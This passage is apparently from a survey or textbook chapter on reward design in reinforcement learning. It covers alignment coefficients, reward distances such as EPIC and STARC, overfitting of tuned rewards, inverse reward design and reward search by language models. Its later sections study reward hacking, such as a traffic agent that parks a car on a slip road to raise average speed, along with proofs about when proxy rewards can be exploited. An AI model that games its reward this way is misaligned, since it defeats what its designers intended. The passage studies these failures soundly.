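P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. This formula is called Kendall's tau-b, and it ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate it with a reward that gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the safe drive and a 10 percent chance of the crash, which has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while a person would probably rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs formed by these four items, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

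The coefficient counts every pair equally, however serious the disagreement. A reward that made one trivial mistake among the six pairs would also score 0.67. If the mistake about the gamble were the only one in a set of 12 items, which form 66 pairs, the coefficient would be 64/66, or 0.97. A score close to 1 can therefore hide the kind of error that the indifference point reveals, so it is useful to look at the pairs in disagreement too.

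Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, for episodes that never end, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the items in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, shaping can reverse the order of a pair.

To test whether the coefficient helps designers, they ran a study with 11 people who had studied or worked on reinforcement learning. The task was a small gridworld called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent must find food and water. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, with video clips, and then repeatedly chose between two reward functions.

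Each participant worked under three conditions. In one they saw only the reward functions, in another they also saw each function's coefficient, and in the last they saw the coefficient and a plot comparing the rankings. A choice was successful if agents trained with the chosen reward did better on the task metric than agents trained with the alternative.

| Information shown | Successful choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
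|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

The differences from the first condition were statistically significant for both measures. When participants saw only the reward functions, 55 percent did no better than chance. Participants took longer on average without the coefficient, but these differences were not significant. The comparison also leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

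These results probably overstate how useful the coefficient would be in practice. Muslimani and colleagues generated the ranking from the task metric instead of asking a human expert, then used the same metric to decide which choices were successful. The ranking was therefore perfectly consistent and agreed exactly with the final test. The gap between the two rewards was also large in most pairs, with one producing agents that avoided hunger for about 30 to 50 steps out of 200 and the other producing agents that managed only one or two. Still, the study shows that even experienced people often can't identify such a bad reward by reading it.

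Real rankings contain mistakes, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient can mislead a designer if the rankings don't reflect what people believe. Ranking more trajectories gives more information but takes longer. The researchers compared coefficients from small sets with those from 1,200 trajectories, using 54 reward functions. The average correlation was 0.83 for sets of 12 and 0.98 for sets of 100. They chose the small sets to include poor, middling and good behaviour, so 12 trajectories from similar agents would probably be less informative.

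### Distances between reward functions

A designer who already has a trusted reward can compare a new one with it directly, without asking anyone to rank trajectories. The usual way to test a new reward is to train an agent on it and watch the result. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can mislead, because training can fail even when the reward is right and succeed even when it is wrong. For example, if people prefer A to B and B to C, an agent whose reward ranks A first but C above B will still go to A, and the error appears only when A is no longer available.

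Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work either, because two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping or a positive scaling factor can look completely different and still have the same best policies. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore such differences.

EPIC first removes the shaping. For every state s, it computes m(s), the average reward R for a random action and a random next state. It then replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

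C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

where a is the action and M is the average of m over all states. Apart from the constant γM, this adds potential-based shaping with m as the potential. If someone has already shaped the reward with a potential Φ, the values of m change by just enough to cancel it.

An example with two states, A and B, shows the cancellation. The agent can move to either state from either state, γ is 0.9, and the original reward is 1 for any move into B. The shaped reward uses a potential of 0 for A and 10 for B.

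| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after the first stage of EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the shaped reward, m is 5 for A and −5 for B, and M is 0. The reward for moving from A to B therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5, the same as for the original reward.

Next, EPIC calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, meaning single moves from one state to another. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by 10 makes no difference. The distance is

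D = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the example, ρ is 1, so the distance is 0. Correlating the unconverted rewards would have given 0.38.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which a moving point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared four rewards learned from data with the true reward. The two closest had EPIC distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them earned true returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 earned by agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78 and led to returns of −27 and −31. The gap remained when the researchers moved the wall and trained new agents. Four rewards are a small sample, but the difference between the good and bad pairs is large.

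They also proved an upper limit on regret, the true return an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward. The limit is proportional to the EPIC distance, so regret falls to zero as the distance does. But the multiplier includes 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at a discount factor γ of 0.99, and it grows further if the chosen transitions don't represent the agents' behavior well. The limit is therefore mainly useful for distances very close to zero.

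The choice of transitions matters because EPIC can't detect an error in a part of the task that the transitions don't cover. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a deliberately bad reward called Mirage. It matches the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30. With transitions from random movement, its distance from the true reward was only 0.017, less than half that of the best learned reward. With transitions from an expert, who never goes near the spot, the distance was almost zero. Only a mixture of expert and random movement revealed the error, giving a distance of 0.40.

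The same thing could easily happen in driving. If the transitions come from careful drivers, they will contain few or no crashes, so a reward with a far too small collision penalty will look almost identical to one with the right penalty.

Sampling can also be too broad. EPIC's first stage averages over random pairs of states, some of which represent physically impossible moves. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for such moves because its training data contained nothing like them. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, that accounts for how the environment actually moves from one state to another.

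*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that depend on the environment. Like EPIC, these ignore differences in shaping and scale. They also ignore differences that disappear when rewards are averaged over an action's possible next states, because these can't affect behaviour. For example, suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 10 for reaching one state and 0 for the other gives the same expected return as a reward of 5 for reaching either. The EPIC distance between these two reward functions can be greater than zero, but every STARC distance between them is zero.

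To remove all these differences, one version of STARC takes any fixed policy, such as random movement, and computes V(s), the expected return from each state under that policy. It then replaces the reward for each action with the average of R + γV(s′) − V(s) over the states the action can lead to, which is again potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. Finally, it divides each resulting reward function by its overall size and measures the distance between the two functions.

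STARC's main advantage is a stronger guarantee. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of a policy under the true reward R₁ and the other reward R₂. Whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses a limited amount of true return:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

The constant U does not depend on the rewards. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance always means that some such switch would cause a large loss. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

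EPIC has neither guarantee. Its upper limit on regret depends on the size of the numbers in the reward, and those numbers can be huge even when all policies earn nearly the same return. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can provide a lower limit for every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same return, so even opposite rewards cause no regret. STARC avoids this problem by measuring the distance for one environment, so a designer has to measure it again if the environment changes.

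In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, EPIC and DARD each had a correlation of 0.78 with regret, while a comparable STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86. This advantage is modest, and random environments may not resemble the tasks people care about.

In larger environments, a program has to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate can be far off. Skalse and colleagues compared several rewards for a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct value is 0. The estimate for the opposite reward was 1.71, and the others fell in between, so the order was as expected. But someone with only one candidate and an estimate of 0.90 could not tell whether the reward was equivalent to the true one.

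All these distances also need a reference reward, which nobody has for driving. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark makers could learn one from a large amount of human data and use it as a stand-in. A candidate's EPIC distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. If there is no reference, they suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, reasoning that agreement makes a reward more likely to be correct. Agreement seems like weak evidence if the methods learned from the same people or data, since they could all have picked up the same mistake.

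Reward distances are easier to use when the task metric is simple but hard to learn from. In the boat race, we could compare each denser candidate reward with a reference reward of 1 for finishing, as long as the transitions included both the finish line and the lagoon.

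## Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers write a reward, train an agent, watch what it does, change the reward and train again, rather than calculating indifference points or distances between rewards. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and company research labs, and 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward. The driving researchers who described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error.

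Eighteen of the 24 judged a reward by watching the trained agent, and 15 plotted a measure of performance. When an agent stopped improving too early, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its hyperparameters, which are settings a designer fixes before training, such as the discount factor.

A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error keeps the changes that help with the current algorithm, hyperparameters and environment, which together form the learning context. The designer doesn't check whether the same changes would help in another context. But rewards get reused, and 15 of the 24 practitioners had started from one that someone else had written.

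### Reward overfitting

In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does worse on new data. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards, with learning contexts in place of data. Let D₁ be the contexts in which the designer tuned the reward, and D the wider range in which people might use it. Let E[M | r, D] be the average task metric M of agents trained with reward r in the contexts D. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ for which

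E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

The overfit reward r₁ gives better results than r₂ under the conditions where the designer tuned it, but worse results overall. An overfit reward may still describe the task correctly, because the definition is about what agents learn from the training they get, which can be far from the best policy for their reward.

### Thousands of rewards for one gridworld

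Booth and colleagues looked for overfitting in Hungry-Thirsty, the gridworld in which Muslimani and colleagues later tested their coefficient. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for one step. An agent that isn't thirsty becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The task metric again counts the steps without hunger.

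Each reward function in these experiments depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers describe it: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither, in that order. Using the task metric as the reward gives [0, 0, 1, 1].

Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped rewards that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the estimated return of every action in every state. They scored each reward by the total number of steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes. They repeated this with different discount factors and different learning rates, which determine how much each new experience changes the estimates.

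They also trained four algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards, for 5,000 episodes each. Q-learning stores its value estimates in a table; DDQN uses a neural network instead; and A2C and PPO train a network to choose actions directly. For each pair of contexts, they compared the two rankings of the rewards using Kendall's tau-b, the formula behind the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Unrelated rankings score about 0.

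| Contexts compared | Rewards | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 54 percent chance of also beating it at 0.8.

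Some of this disagreement would remain even with a perfect learner, because changing the discount factor can change the best policy, as in the pacing example. Changing the learning rate doesn't change the best policy, yet the correlation for learning rate is only 0.11. Chance differences between runs also push the correlations towards zero, since each result is an average of only ten runs.

The reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.0] gave very different results with two of the algorithms. DDQN agents trained on it spent 232,055 steps without hunger, or about 46 per episode, while A2C agents spent 107, or about one every 47 episodes. When Booth and colleagues ran this comparison another 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. Part of the original gap was luck, as is likely when an example is picked for its large gap, but DDQN's average was still about nine times A2C's.

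Scaling and shifting a reward can affect learning even when the ranking of policies stays the same. The reward [−0.5, −0.5, 10, 10] is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 10.5, minus 0.5 per step. Every episode lasts 200 steps, so this reward ranks all policies exactly as the task metric does, and the EPIC distance between them is zero. Q-learning agents trained with this reward accumulated about 300,000 steps without hunger, and A2C agents about 60,000. Of all 107 rewards, the task metric worked best for A2C. Comparing two reward functions directly can't reveal such differences, because they arise during learning.

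### Comparing algorithms on a tuned reward

The reward strongly affects whether Q-learning does better in Hungry-Thirsty with a discount factor of 0.99 or 0.5. The figures below are steps without hunger over 2,000 episodes, averaged over 1,000 runs. They are rounded midpoints of the ranges that Booth and colleagues published.

| Reward | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5] | 99,000 | 10,000 |
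| [−0.5, −0.5, −0.1, −0.05] | 9,000 | 96,000 |
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 98,000 | 101,000 |

Someone who tuned the reward at 0.99 and arrived at the one in the first row would conclude that 0.99 is about ten times as good as 0.5, while someone who tuned it at 0.5 and arrived at the one in the second row would conclude the opposite. The reward in the last row is a rescaled version of the task metric, and the two settings do about equally well with it. Booth and colleagues picked the first two rewards because their differences were unusually large, so a typical tuned reward would mislead less.

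Booth and colleagues are particularly worried about ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to measure how much it contributes. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, performance may fall without it only because the reward no longer suits the algorithm. They would then credit the component with an improvement that came from the tuning. The same thing can happen when researchers tune a reward for their new algorithm for months and then run an older algorithm once with that reward.

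Retuning the reward with equal effort for each version of the algorithm would be fairer. Researchers could also train every version with several rewards and report all the combinations. Booth and colleagues, like Knox, suggest writing the reward twice and treating the second version as a hyperparameter of the particular algorithm. They show that an ablation can mislead in this way, but not how many published ones do, because they didn't rerun any.

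### Thirty experts and one small task

Booth and colleagues also watched people design rewards. They gave 30 participants, mostly graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, an hour to train the best agent they could in Hungry-Thirsty. Each participant chose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters. Participants knew that the agent's aim was to eat as much as possible and that the positions of the food and water would vary.

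The researchers then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy for the task metric. The two policies performed equally well for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53 percent) had submitted a reward that was wrong in at least one layout.

Nearly all participants (97 percent) shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Most (83 percent) chose reward values by considering how good each state seemed. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time.

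One participant's reward was [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. According to Booth and colleagues, the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the reward is highest for being neither hungry nor thirsty and lowest for being both.

To see why, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance on the 4×4 grid that most participants used. Assume that drinking on every step prevents thirst, and ignore discounting. An agent that reaches the food without becoming thirsty can eat for nine steps on average before a tenth meal on which thirst sets in. A successful trip then earns the following:

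| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| The meal on which thirst sets in | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

Drinking for the same 29 steps earns 8.7. Only 39 percent of trips go this well, since the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹. On the rest, the agent has to turn back before eating. Averaged over all trips, setting out for food earns about −1.4 and takes 17 steps, while drinking for 17 steps earns 5.1. If the food is only three steps away, the two choices earn almost the same.

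Each meal earns 0.7 more than another drink would, and each thirsty step on the way back earns 1.3 less. A ranking of the states doesn't show these amounts, or how many steps the agent must spend in a bad state to reach a good one. The reward [−0.02, 0, −0.01, 1] ranks the four states in the same order as the participant's reward, but with it a successful trip earns about 8.8 and drinking earns nothing.

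Another participant warned that an agent would collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which gives 0.5 for being hungry at the water. This reward failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also report reward overfitting by 15 of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easiest layouts. The researchers trained DDQN, PPO and A2C, with fixed standard settings, on every reward each person had tried. They counted a submission as overfit if an earlier reward by the same person beat it by a set margin with at least one of the three algorithms. For example, DDQN accumulated 138,092 steps without hunger when trained on a reward one participant had tried, but 1,031 when trained on the reward that participant submitted.

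This is weaker evidence than the experiments with thousands of rewards. The researchers' definition of overfitting requires the submitted reward to do better with the algorithm and settings that the participant chose, but they never checked this. Some participants may have picked a worse reward instead of overfitting. The margin was also only 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes, while the DDQN average for the reward discussed earlier changed by more than 90,000 when the researchers repeated the runs. On a stricter test that averaged results across the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted.

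These results all come from one small gridworld, and Booth and colleagues say that other tasks deserve the same study. Overfitting might well be worse in those tasks. The gridworld's reward has only four numbers, which leaves little room for shaping, whereas a driving reward can have a dozen terms.

### Inverse reward design

One response is to have the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as definitive. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The reward may be quite wrong in other environments.

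In their method, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps spent on grass. Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w a candidate for the weights the designer really meant. The agent first works out how it would behave in the training environment if it maximised v. Let f be the average feature counts of that behaviour. The probability of each candidate is then

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f) / Z(w)

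P(w) is the probability of the candidate w before the agent sees v. The product w·f is how good the behaviour would be if w were right, and β is how competent the agent assumes the designer to be. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·f) over every reward the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate that rates all behaviour highly would be given too much probability.

Suppose a designer tests a robot only on grass and dirt, and the robot later comes across lava. The count for lava in f is zero, so the lava weight has no effect on w·f, and the written reward gives no information about it. If −10 and +10 were equally likely lava weights before, they still are. A robot that maximised average reward would treat lava as worth 0 and might drive across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample several candidates for w from P(w | v) and plan for the worst of them, so it assumes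 −10 and goes round the lava.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a gridworld with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in the test. Agents using the method entered the lava less often than agents that took the reward literally. In harder versions, the agents saw only 50 numbers describing each cell, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. The method still helped, but it worked less well when the written reward depended on a classifier that sorted cells into the known types of terrain and could mislabel lava as the target.

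The method takes a lot of computation because, to find Z(w), the agent must solve a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations, such as a random sample of rewards, but even these need repeated planning, which is much harder outside a gridworld. The agent is also overcautious because it plans for the worst case. It avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as unfamiliar lava, so the researchers suggest that it should ask the designer instead.

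Booth and colleagues see their study as support for inverse reward design, because many of the rewards were wrong in some layouts but right in others, and so were useful evidence of what the participants wanted. But the method assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tested it, and five of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts. It also assumes that the designer's mistakes are random, whereas ranking states by how good they seem is a systematic mistake. Inverse reward design was built for changes of environment, so it doesn't deal with overfitting to an algorithm.

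### Reward search by language models

Language models can now write, test and revise reward functions. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential early system for doing this. The researchers gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's source code, and had it write 16 reward functions. They trained an agent on each and scored the agents with the task metric. GPT-4 then received the best reward function, with a summary of how the value of each of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for up to 400 candidate rewards. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of the 29 simulated robot tasks.

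The goal of the search is to find the reward R that maximises F(A(R)), where A is the learning algorithm and F is the task metric. As with the rewards that Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed, the resulting reward is likely to suit one particular learner. Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues on how much a reward's success depends on the algorithm, and give this dependence as a reason for showing GPT-4 the training summaries.

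Eureka trained the final agents for every reward with the same version of PPO, using settings that other researchers had tuned for the human-written rewards. This gave the human-written rewards an advantage, but the Eureka rewards also had one, because the search had tested hundreds of candidates with those same settings.

Later systems evaluate candidate rewards differently. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) found that Eureka could produce a humanoid robot that threw a package to its destination when the instruction was to push it there gently. Their system has GPT-5 look at images of the trained agent and explain which parts of the instruction it failed to follow. The resulting rewards produced behaviour that followed the instructions more closely, with similar success rates. Lee and colleagues assume a fixed learning procedure and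 trained all their agents with the same algorithm, SAC.

The broadest comparison so far is *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which tests six published search methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. It uses the same learning algorithm for every candidate reward within each benchmark. For two of the four benchmarks, the researchers chose a modest version of PPO because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks with almost any reasonable reward. The benefit of a better reward therefore depends on how strong the learner is.

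They also measured the EPIC distance between the rewards found by four methods and the reward supplied with each benchmark. Over five rounds of search, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task on one benchmark, and rose in 10. Rewards closer to the supplied one didn't lead to better scores. These results could mean that the search was fitting rewards to the learner, or that many different rewards suit a task equally well. The measurement used only situations that a competent agent encounters, so it could have missed differences in other situations.

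*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested rewards found by search more severely, although without a language model. The rewards gave a gridworld agent credit for four events, such as picking up an object or opening a door, and the search adjusted twelve numbers that set the amount of credit. Metoyer compared CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates did well, with picking candidates at random. Each candidate's score was the agent's average success rate over training on two tasks.

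The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 during the search but 0.587 in new runs with different random seeds. The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell in the new runs, while those of all three random-search finalists rose and ended up slightly higher. Metoyer suggests that CMA-ES had selected candidates that scored well by luck, since each search score came from only three runs per task. A search can therefore overfit to random variation between runs as well as to an algorithm.

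The reward that Metoyer selected from the CMA-ES search helped more than the task reward alone on a third task that the search hadn't used. But agents solved that task in only 4 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for a reward with events written for that task. Metoyer then added an action that let the agent collect all the reward currently available from the four events at once. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. The search had been run without this action, so it couldn't have selected against rewards that agents could exploit this way.

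Metoyer therefore changed the seeds, the task and the available actions, but kept the same PPO learner. In their main comparisons, Ma and colleagues, Lee and colleagues and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also score rewards with the algorithm used to find them. Their results are good evidence that the search methods work, since anyone can run a new search for a new learner. They don't show whether a reward found with one algorithm would work with another, which matters if somebody publishes that reward in a benchmark.

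The extra computation is an obvious reason not to try several learners during the search. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) notes that the only way to evaluate a candidate reward is to train a policy with it, and that this training takes up most of the computation. *RF-Agent* (2026), which organises the search as a tree, has the same limitation. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) adds that the average candidate fails, so a designer needs several searches to find a good one. But a designer could test just the winning reward with a second algorithm, which would add a handful of training runs to the 40 or 400 already used in the search.

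## Why a better learner can do worse on a flawed reward

Other people may use a published reward with much stronger learners than its designer did. A reward that worked well at first can then cause problems, because a stronger learner can find policies that never came up in the designer's tests.

Suppose an environment allows only four policies. The true return in the table comes from a reward function that expresses the task exactly, so it serves as the task metric.

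| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |
| D | 10 | −5 |

A weak learner that can reach only policies A, B and C settles on C, which has the highest proxy and true returns of the three. The two returns are perfectly correlated across these three policies. A stronger learner finds D, which has the highest proxy return but the lowest true return. The correlation across all four policies is −0.91, even though the reward is unchanged.

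This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, the true return typically rises with the proxy return at first, then falls while the proxy return keeps rising.

### Larger networks on nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents do worse on flawed rewards, using four simulated tasks. The agents controlled a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or flew a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid*. The researchers wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on them and evaluated the agents with the true reward. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100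 to 10,000 depending on the task.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True return falls in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost given too little weight | No | No |
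| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Smooth movement given too little weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a slip road, and the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, which can earn a higher reward. Suppose all 20 cars would drive at 28 metres per second if the car merged, but the other 19 would drive at 30 if it stayed stopped. Stopping it raises the average speed from 28 to 28.5, even though that car never arrives.

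In the epidemic simulation, the larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy scored worse on the true reward, which also included a penalty for the political damage of restricting people before they could see signs of an outbreak.

The glucose result depends on which objective counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues chose the patient's expected costs, and the larger networks reduced health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) later reversed this in a glucose task, with health as the true objective and a proxy that favoured saving money on insulin.

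Pan and colleagues varied capability in three other ways. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true return and left the proxy return about the same. Giving the epidemic agent better information by increasing random testing for infection lowered the true return slightly. In *Riverraid*, the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true return rose and then fell. A "No" in the table therefore applies only to network size.

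The researchers built these proxies to be flawed, so we can't use the five failures out of nine to estimate how often rewards fail in practice. The experiment is better evidence that a failure can appear abruptly, with little warning from tests on smaller networks.

The correlation between proxy and true returns was also a poor warning sign. Across 30 episodes from a single agent, it was usually positive, even where the true return fell as networks grew. This can happen because all 30 episodes come from the same policy, so their correlation doesn't show how the proxy would rank a different policy.

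Pan and colleagues then tried to detect bad agents without the true reward, by measuring how much an agent's actions differed from those of a trusted agent. Each of their three main detectors did well on some tasks but scored under 60 percent on at least one. Random guessing would score 50 percent. The tests were small, with 10 to 23 agents per task.

### When two rewards can disagree

Could a careful designer write a simpler proxy that never causes this problem? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

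J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. Policies C and D are such a pair. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a disagreement. The definition is relative to an environment and a set of policies, so two rewards can be hackable on one set and unhackable on another.

Their main result covers all stationary stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, if two rewards are unhackable on this set and neither gives every policy the same return, they rank all the policies identically. A proxy that ranks the policies even slightly differently from the true reward must therefore reverse the order of some pair, unless it gives every policy the same return.

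The argument is easiest to follow for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start of an episode and keep to it. Suppose the best, middle and worst policies have true returns of 10, 6 and 0 and proxy returns of 10, 2 and 0, so both rewards rank them in the same order. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.4 and the worst one otherwise has an expected return of 4 under both rewards. The true reward ranks this mixture below the middle policy, but the proxy ranks it above. To rule out every such disagreement, the middle policy must lie the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards. This holds for every other policy too, so one set of returns must be a rescaled copy of the other.

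A stationary policy can't remember a coin toss, so Skalse and colleagues need a different proof for that case. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Record each policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Its return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards.
2. Treat the visit counts as a point in space. All points with the same return then lie on a flat surface, and each reward has its own set of parallel surfaces.
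3. Start from a policy that takes every action with some probability. Small adjustments to those probabilities can move its point in any direction the environment allows.
4. If the two rewards' surfaces through this point differ, there is a wedge between them in which one return rises and the other falls. Some policy lies in that wedge, so the rewards are hackable.
5. Unhackable rewards must therefore have the same surfaces and increase on the same side of them. Because returns are sums of this simple kind, the agreement extends to all policies.

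The result still holds if we restrict the set to policies within any fixed margin of the best return, or to policies that are almost deterministic, because small adjustments to a policy in every direction remain possible.

For a finite set of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that for any reward there is another, non-constant one that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair. This is because when a designer gradually changes a reward into its opposite, the first change in the ranking is a tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, every non-constant reward either rises or falls along that line, so only one order and its reverse are possible.

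Suppose a cleaning robot's true reward is 1 for each room it cleans among the attic, bedroom and kitchen, while the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, the two rewards never rank two choices in opposite orders. They can if the robot may also act randomly. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise doing nothing earns an expected 0.5 under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. A proxy that counts only the attic reverses a true ranking even without randomness, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

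Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely a learner is to reach either policy. Their theorem shows that the reward functions alone can't guarantee against hacking when all stochastic policies are available, but it doesn't imply that a particular learner will fail.

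*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a similar result for agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. On large sets of policies, a model that ranks policies differently from the real environment will almost always put some pair in the opposite order, even if the reward is right. For models, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that such a reversal can be avoided.

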